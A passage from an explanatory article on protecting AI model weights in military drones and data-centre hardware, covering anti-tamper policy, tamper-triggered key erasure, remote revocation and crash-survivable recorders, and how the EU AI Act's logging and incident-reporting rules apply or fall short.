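On 4 February 1999, seven weeks before it lost the F-117, the Pentagon issued a memorandum on using anti-tamper techniques in new weapons. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the directive that replaced it, defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, roughly the features of a weapon whose loss would most help an enemy. The aims include slowing the development of countermeasures and preventing unintended technology transfer, which correspond to countering and copying.

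Under the directive, programmes must choose protections by weighing how much damage a compromise would do against how exposed the system will be. A cheap attack drone that always flies over enemy troops may therefore need more protection than a costlier system that stays at a base, if the drone's contents are valuable enough. The policy also covers exports, since an ally could lose a weapon or a customer could examine it. The Air Force runs the policy for the whole Pentagon, and each service has to evaluate its protections independently of the programme that designed them.

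The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, still lists the directive as current in its *DoW Directives* and has not changed it since December 2020. The directive does not mention AI, so officials have to judge for each weapon whether the weights count as critical. The Pentagon classifies much of the detail, and outsiders cannot tell how well the weights in an American drone are protected from an examiner.

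### Erasing keys when someone opens the case

A system that detects tampering can erase an encryption key much faster than it can erase a model. Overwriting a 4 GB model on a memory card that writes 100 megabytes a second takes 40 seconds. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and the captor cannot read the encrypted weights without it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes tamper-detecting enclosures for the processors used in AI data centres. A fine conductive mesh runs through the wall of the enclosure. If someone drills or cuts it, its electrical properties change and a circuit erases the cryptographic keys. Other sensors watch for abnormal temperature, voltage, radiation or laser light, and a battery keeps the system working when the main power is off. Some designs would also destroy the processor with a voltage surge or a small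 charge of heat-producing material.

Enclosures of this kind have protected cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American government standard for such equipment. They found no public report of anyone breaking these four, but thought that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. An AI processor is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must pass through the protective wall.

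Better protection for AI processors is some years away. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sealed module that would hold a model's weights and do all its calculations inside. It notes that the current version of FIPS 140 was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, and cites leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance that could stop such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module would probably take longer, and it would not prevent distillation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that chip makers have to design such features in before manufacture begins, so a laboratory that waits for a theft before seeking them will then have to wait years to get them.

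A drone would need a lighter and cheaper version of these enclosures, and a crash could break the battery or the erasing circuit while leaving the key readable in a surviving chip. Designers can reduce this risk by making loss of power erase the key too, but then a flat battery in a warehouse will disable a working drone.

False alarms can easily do more damage than captures. Suppose that an army has 1,000 devices, that an enemy captures five a year, and that each device has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of erasing its key by mistake. The expected number of mistakes in a year is

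$$1000 \times 365 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 36.5$$

Even if every capture triggered an erasure, about 88 percent of erasures would disable equipment the army still held. To make mistakes no more common than captures, the designers would have to cut the daily chance of a mistaken erasure to 1 in 73,000. They could restore the keys of a device at a base, but not of one in flight.

An enemy might also trigger a tamper response on purpose. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that an attacker who could do this might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. An enemy could use the same mechanism to stop a drone without firing a missile.

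### Keys that disappear without power

Operators can avoid some of these problems by waiting until just before launch to load the key, and storing it in memory that needs power to keep its contents. If the drone crashes and its battery disconnects, the key disappears even if no sensor detects the crash, and a captor can't recover it by connecting a new battery.

This protection fails if the drone lands softly with its power on, or if the captor reaches it quickly and chills the memory. A brief loss of power in flight would also leave the drone without its model. The equipment that loads the keys becomes worth capturing too, particularly if it holds the keys for a whole batch of drones and is kept near the front.

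Where the device keeps its readable weights also matters. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering every weight of three small networks from the main memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer from the same family as those in the Russian drones. It proposes decrypting weights only inside the processor, a little at a time, so that main memory never holds a readable copy.

The enclosure can also supply the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a device that measures its own enclosure each time it starts and calculates the key from the result. Cutting into the enclosure changes the measurements, so the captor can no longer produce the key, even if the device was off at the time. Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key might take seconds, which is too slow to detect an attack on a running device, so active sensors would be needed as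 well. A hard landing that bent the enclosure would also make the key unrecoverable, which is useful for a drone that won't be flown again but a problem if the owner hopes to repair the machine.

### Revoking a device from a distance

An owner with a working connection can order a device to erase its keys, and can tell the rest of its network to ignore the device. The captor can block the erase order by putting the device in a metal box. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had no radio to receive such an order.

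Designers can make a device stop working unless it regularly receives fresh permission. If each permission lasts 24 hours, a captor gets at most 24 hours of normal use. But an army unit whose communications fail for two days would also lose the use of its own machines. The scheme also requires a clock that the captor can't stop or turn back.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building permission checks into data-centre processors, with thousands of separate security blocks spread across each chip so that a thief could not disable the checks by attacking one place. This would make stolen processors less useful, but anyone who had already extracted the weights could still run them on other hardware.

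Revocation has the same limit on a drone. Oesch and colleagues note that it can cut off future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that an attacker has extracted. It works best when the captured device still has access to something valuable, such as an army's network, and does little to protect what is already on the device. They also advise owners to decide in advance what a device may keep doing when it cannot contact anyone. A heart monitor should probably keep working, but an armed drone might do better to turn back.

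### Limiting what one device can reveal

Separate keys let an owner cut off one lost device without disabling the others, but they do not help once a captor has extracted weights that the whole fleet shares. So Oesch and colleagues also suggest giving devices different models. An owner could keep those models from sharing weaknesses by training them to make different mistakes. Researchers have trained models this way, but usually for use together as a group. Nobody yet knows how well the method would protect a fleet in which each device carries only one model.

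Designers can also tie a model to its hardware, so that a copied file works poorly on any other machine. One scheme relied on a secret key in the device. Oesch and colleagues report that researchers later recovered information about the key from the locked model and its answers, without reading the key itself.

Another measure makes the weights harder to record while leaving the model's behaviour alone. Many networks pass a sum through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If *w* is the weight before the function, *v* the weight after it and *x* the input, then for any positive number *d*

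$$\frac{v}{d}\,\text{ReLU}(d\,w\,x) = v\,\text{ReLU}(w\,x)$$

A device could choose new values of *d* and shuffle the order of its calculations every time it starts. An examiner who recorded its power use over many starts would be averaging measurements of different numbers. But an examiner can also make many recordings without restarting the device. Rounding can break the equality in models that store weights in few bits. The method also leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a disguise that works against the model will keep working.

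The simplest way to limit a loss is to put less on the device. A drone that only has to recognise vehicles does not need a general language model, and it needs terrain images only for its next flight. No examiner, however patient, can recover data the device never held. But a specialised model can reveal its owner's intentions. A captor who finds a model that recognises only propane tanks and electrical substations has learned what its owner plans to attack. Keeping data elsewhere also requires a connection, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the drone.

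### What the locks hide from investigators

Because the recovered module was unencrypted, Ukrainian officials could show which targets the Zaporizhzhia drones had been trained to attack. If its makers had used the measures described above, Ukraine would have been less able to counter the drones, and investigators of the three deaths would have lost evidence of the targets people had set for them. Sensors in an enclosure cannot distinguish a lawful search from an enemy's, and the examiners who gather evidence for a court may even work in the same laboratory as those who serve the enemy's army.

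The same problem arises in peacetime. If a delivery drone injures someone, accident investigators need to know what its camera recorded, what its model recognised and whether a person overrode it. But a cautious manufacturer may have designed the drone to erase its encryption keys after a violent impact, so the crash under investigation could also make those records unreadable.

Encryption is a smaller obstacle to investigators than erasure, because a court can order a company within its jurisdiction to unlock a file, but not to restore a key that no longer exists. The weights are the most valuable thing on the device to a thief, but they are also the easiest to replace, since an honest owner normally has another copy and can give investigators the same version of the model to test. The record of the flight is often irreplaceable because the owner may have no other copy.

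Data centres face a milder version of this conflict. Gekker and colleagues write that organisations hold back from confidential computing partly because they are unsure how to respond to an incident without looking inside the protected part of a chip. For their own sealed module, they suggest signed error reports or a restricted stream of diagnostic data that reveals nothing about the weights.

An owner can keep a system secret and still investigate its accidents. After the 1987 crash in Nevada, the Air Force compiled a 322-page report covering maintenance, the pilot's condition and his radio conversations. According to Richelson, the Air Force's press release the day after the crash was five sentences long and came only after news agencies had called. By contrast, after an airliner crash, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates civil air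 accidents, briefs reporters at least once a day, and the public can expect a detailed report.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure, to resist attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. Article 12 also requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

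Article 73 requires the supplier to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The supplier must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

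These rules leave a gap for tamper responses. Article 12 does not require logs to survive a crash, or a system to store them apart from its weights. The ban on alterations applies to what a supplier does while investigating, so it might not cover a device that erases its keys on impact, before any investigation begins. The Act also gives an injured person no direct right to the logs. That person can complain to an authority, which can demand documents and, in some circumstances, source code.

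The AI Act applies only in part to the civilian machines that most resemble a military drone. Civil drones and cars come under separate EU safety laws, and future rules under those laws must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the one for logging. Those requirements do not include the duty to report serious incidents, although aviation has its own reporting rules. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

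The Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor operates them. A farmer or soldier injured by a European army's drone on exercise could not rely on the Act's rules about logs, and neither could civilians abroad harmed by a weapon made in the EU. If a company sells one system to both armies and civilian customers, the Act still applies to the civilian product, but an army that buys it for purely military use has no duties under the Act. Even without this exemption, the relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia would have had no claim under the Act, because the drones were Russian weapons and Ukraine is not an EU member.

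### A recorder separate from the weights

An airliner carries flight recorders built to survive a crash that destroys almost everything else. A drone could carry a small recorder like these, with its own storage and keys, outside any enclosure designed to destroy its contents. It would record the model version, the targets and limits people had loaded, the commands they sent later, and what the model recognised before it acted.

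This would not take much storage. Ten entries a second at 200 bytes each come to 7.2 megabytes for an hour's flight. Adding one compressed 100-kilobyte picture a second brings the total to about 367 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card.

Designers can protect such a record better than they can protect the weights, because a drone has to decrypt its weights to use them but never needs to read its own log. It can therefore use public-key encryption for the log, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The drone carries only the locking key and investigators keep the unlocking key somewhere safe, so an examiner who took the whole drone apart would not find the unlocking key. Unencrypted entries in working memory would be exposed, so the recorder should encrypt each entry immediately.

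Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the record. The recorder can give each event *eᵢ* a short digital fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *H* is a function that turns any data into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one event changes every fingerprint after it. A forger with the device could recalculate them all, so the recorder should also sign the entries with a secret key. If a tamper sensor erases that signing key along with the key to the weights, the captor is locked out of the model and nobody can add a properly signed entry afterwards, which helps to preserve the evidence.

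The record would still have gaps. Whoever designs the recorder can leave out whatever might embarrass the owner. A captor who keeps the drone running can show false scenes to its camera, and the recorder will log them. Oesch and colleagues point out that a correct model in storage does not prove that a later calculation used it, so a fingerprint of the stored model cannot establish which model the drone used. Investigators could check by running the owner's copy of the model on the recorded pictures and comparing its outputs with the log.

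Deciding who should hold the unlocking key is harder. For a civilian drone, a national accident investigator could hold it, or the designers could split it so that the manufacturer and a court had to act together. The manufacturer would lose little either way, since the record contains none of its weights. In a war, the investigators with the strongest claim to the record may work for the enemy, who would also use it to study the drone's routes and targets. A neutral body could hold the key and release only what a court needed, but both sides would have to trust it, and the drone's owner would have to install the recorder.

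Armies have their own reasons to want a recorder. A commander whose drone has hit the wrong building needs to know whether the model failed, the target list was wrong or the enemy deceived the camera. An army could therefore fit recorders to its drones and keep the unlocking key for itself. It would then learn from its mistakes, as the Air Force did from the 1987 crash, but the people its drones had injured would see the record only if the army chose to share it.
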